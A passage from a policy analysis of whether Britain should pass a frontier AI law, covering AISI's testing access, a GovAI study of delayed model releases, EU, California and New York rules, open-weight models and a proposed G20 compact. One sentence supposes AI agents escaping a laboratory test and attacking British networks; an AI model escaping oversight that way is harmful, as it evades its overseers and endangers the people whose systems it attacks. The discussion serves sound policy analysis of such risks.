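Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

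Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### Selling in Britain

Byrne's reply has plenty of precedent. A Japanese carmaker has to meet British safety standards for the cars it sells in Britain, and an American drug company needs the medicines regulator's approval to sell its medicines there, wherever their factories are. Data protection law also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain.

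The leading developers also have a larger presence in Britain than Reynolds's argument suggests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Enforcement is slower against a company with no British presence, such as Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. The data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, but an appeal tribunal did not confirm that British law covered its conduct until October 2025.

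A rule about sales could stop a company from launching a model in Britain before AISI had tested it, and could make the company submit safety evidence and report incidents. But it would protect much less against accidents in an American laboratory. If agents escaped from a test there and attacked British networks, it would make no difference whether the model was on sale in Britain. Burnham's main worry, that companies are using AI to build more capable AI, also concerns work done before a model has any customers.

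Reynolds therefore makes a good point about controls on training, as Byrne does about launches. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most of the advanced developers are outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach" but still recommends domestic powers.

### Why a company might stay or leave

A company would presumably compare the cost of a British duty with what it earns in Britain. Most of the leading developers already let AISI test at least some of their models, so a law that demanded only this would add little to their costs. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly suggests that companies might leave if Britain imposed requirements they did not already meet.

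Cost may not be the only consideration. A developer might refuse a British demand that it could easily afford if it expected dozens of other governments to make the same demand. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a legal duty also brings deadlines and penalties.

The American government could also obstruct British testing. Suppose the law had required AISI to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before anyone in Britain could use it. If Anthropic had respected the American request not to share new models with AISI, any British partners might have waited nearly six weeks, until Washington relented in October. Reynolds fears this kind of loss, but it would have been temporary, and British ministers would have had a stronger argument to take to Washington.

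The United States could also retaliate through trade. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes how disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules have stalled a technology agreement between the two countries. American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the original deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. The United States has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. A testing law is not a tax, but it would fall mainly on the same few American companies, so ministers have some reason to expect a hostile response.

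Losing the best models for long would be serious. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Byrne's transcript. Smith gives the example of a flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Someone found it in October with OpenAI's tools. A British bank without such tools would be slower to find its own flaws, while a hacker abroad could still use the tools. But a two-week wait would do far less harm than a permanent withdrawal, and Reynolds does not distinguish between the two.

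The fear that legislation would reduce AISI's access is harder to assess. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes that access as a system of patronage that depends on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspect, of the US government. AISI missed out on Mythos 5.1 when Britain had no frontier law or regulator, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. Legislation could still reduce access, because companies might then share only what an Act required.

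### The study of delayed releases

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the best evidence on whether regulation keeps models out of Britain. Its researchers listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each release reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

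Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, or about 41 and 26 releases. The study counts 68 cases in total, so it seems to count a model twice if a company held it back from both markets.

The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 of the 68 cases. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, for example, the licence for the versions that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready.

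Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but developers delay model releases more often in the EU. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slowness to explain how the rules apply to language models. If that is right, a regulator's conduct can matter as much as the text of the law. A British regulator that published clear guidance and answered developers quickly might cause fewer delays than one with the same powers and a backlog.

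Reynolds can fairly cite the study as evidence that companies sometimes hold models back because of regulation. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules, according to Markeviciute (2026) in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

Other findings support him less. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use the model from the start. Meta accounts for a disproportionate share of the cases, having delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain. Delays have also become less common. GovAI found that companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in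 either market in the first five months of 2026.

It did find that American policy had affected access. Companies had released several models only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

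The study is not conclusive evidence of what a testing law would do, because data protection law burdens developers differently. Complying with data protection law may mean changing a model's training data, which is expensive once training is over, whereas a testing law would mainly require access and time. The study's figures also count minor and major releases equally.

According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, companies say they delay products in Europe out of prudence, while many European policymakers suspect them of making a political point. Google launched its AI-written search summaries in the United States in May 2024, in Britain that August, and in the first EU countries in March 2025. Those dates are consistent with either explanation. If companies do delay products partly to influence legislators, a government that retreats whenever they threaten to leave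 will encourage more threats.

### Rules in the EU, California and New York

Other governments have already imposed duties on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Byrne has this approach in mind.

| Law | What developers must do | Position in December 2026 | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
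| EU AI Act | Document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Took effect in January 2026 | No testing by the state before release; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
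| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No testing by the state before release; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice. The code normally requires them to send the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

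GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release, but its data end before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Compliance has been patchy. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that, when those powers took effect, researchers had assessed 39 of the published summaries of training data and could not find another 20. Even the published ones were often hard to find, and OpenAI's was on a general help page. Some companies seem to have stayed in the EU without doing everything the law requires. Ministers who worry only about withdrawal may be overlooking incomplete compliance, which a regulator would need staff and time to fix.

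California's law has not driven the industry out either, though the state is a special case because so many developers have their headquarters and engineers there. The main developers published safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards promised in its own framework. OpenAI denied this. Such a dispute is possible only because the law requires companies to publish their promises and penalises companies that break them.

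New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The New York law has yet to take effect, so there is no record of compliance. Both state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

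None of these laws routinely requires developers to submit models for official testing before sale. The Commission can evaluate a model, but developers do not need its approval before sale. Companies' willingness to operate under the three laws is therefore good evidence that they would accept a British duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, but weaker evidence that they would accept compulsory testing by AISI.

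The United States may yet adopt stricter rules. The newsletter AI Central reports that the White House considered compulsory evaluation of frontier models in 2026, after Anthropic limited access to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new drugs. If Congress or the president made such tests compulsory, a British requirement would look much less unusual, though American officials would probably still insist on seeing the models first.

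### Relying on the EU or copying it

Britain already gets some benefit from the EU's rules without having any of its own. A developer that fixes a dangerous fault to satisfy the Commission will usually fix it for British customers too, since it has little reason to maintain a less safe version for one country.

That benefit has limits. Developers send their risk and incident reports to Brussels, and British officials have no right to see them. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, the order would cover only the EU. Some products also tend to reach Britain before the EU, so British users could be exposed to a fault before the EU's rules had any effect.

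Sharing information with the EU would help. Before the Commission could enforce the rules, *Looking ahead* (2025) examined how AISI could work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. It suggested common ways of measuring test results, agreements on who tests what, and regular meetings to interpret the findings. The two bodies could share incident reports while keeping some sensitive research separate. This would not need a British Act, but the EU could end it, and confidentiality rules might limit what the AI Office could pass on.

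Britain could also copy duties companies already have. A short Act might require a developer to send a British regulator the same risk report it sends to Brussels, on the same day, and to report serious incidents to both. This would add little work, and a company that had already accepted the duty in the EU, a market of about 450 million people, would struggle to explain why it could not accept it in Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends aligning British rules with the EU's requirements and with the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul.

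Copying would be somewhat complicated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found growing agreement on the broad approach but continuing differences over definitions and scope. A model can count as frontier under EU law but not under California's, because the EU's threshold for training compute is ten times lower. Britain would have to choose one of these thresholds or set a third. Copying would also give the government no right to test a model with its safeguards off, which is what AISI most needs from the developers. To gain that right, ministers would have to go further than any of the three laws and accept some of the risk that Reynolds describes.

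### What no national rule can recall

Open-weight models weaken Byrne's argument more than Reynolds's. A country can set conditions for selling a product, but the developer of an open-weight model might not sell anything in Britain. British users can download the weights once the developer publishes them on a foreign website.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that when a developer withholds a model, it delays other people only until they can get an adequate substitute. DeepSeek shortened that wait in January 2025 when it released R1 and six smaller versions under a licence that let almost anyone use them, and no American laboratory could control their release.

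A British order to keep a model off the market would have the same weakness. If the regulator blocked a new American model for six months and a Chinese company published an equally capable one after two, determined users would wait only two months and then have a model that nobody could switch off. The same could happen if American companies stayed out of Britain because of a new law. A software firm that lost access to Claude might download Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and be subject to fewer safeguards than before.

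A law requiring tests "before release" would also have to specify which date counts as the release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and immediately let people use it on the company's own computers, but published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording both dates, along with the date of the announcement and the date when particular users could run the model.

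Regulators could still limit the use of some downloadable models, because not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Most British businesses would have to rent access from a cloud company. Parliament could require cloud companies that operate in Britain to check who was using the most dangerous models, or to stop offering one after a serious incident. This would do little about the small versions of R1, some of which run on a laptop, or about a criminal who rents computers abroad.

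### The G20 plan and its critics

An international agreement would deal with several of these difficulties. If every large market required the same tests, a developer could not avoid them by skipping Britain, and if China took part, the agreement might also cover Chinese open-weight models.

Burnham wants members of the G20 to agree the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact would cover openness, independent checks on developers, human control of AI, and the use of AI for good. On the last of these, Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate on getting powerful models to "good actors" and keeping them from bad ones. That would be hard to reconcile with publishing a powerful model's weights.

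AISI is due to publish technical proposals before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, when the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham has discussed the plan with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and intended to speak to the head of OpenAI.

When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. There is no timetable for a bill. The government had taken a similar position on 20 November, when it responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' call for an AI Act by stressing the role of existing regulators.

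Byrne welcomed the four principles but asked whether the laboratories would follow them. His committee also wants an international convention, but alongside domestic powers in the short and medium term.

Pressure has also come from inside the state. On 5 December, the day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. Metreweli wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines, and contrasted AISI's annual funding of £80 million with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. The two positions are compatible because Metreweli did not call for a British law, but the legal duty Reynolds rejected would have required much the same thing.

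It is hard to get detailed rules from the G20 because it works by consensus, its members include the United States, China and Russia, and its declarations are not legally binding. Britain persuaded both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley in 2023. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI that about 60 countries signed.

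Timing is another weakness, given AISI's warning about the pace of AI. The Manchester summit is nearly a year away, and Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then. A G20 agreement would also need national laws to make companies comply. If ministers waited until November 2027 to introduce a bill, and it took as long as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has already taken, it would not become law before the end of 2028.
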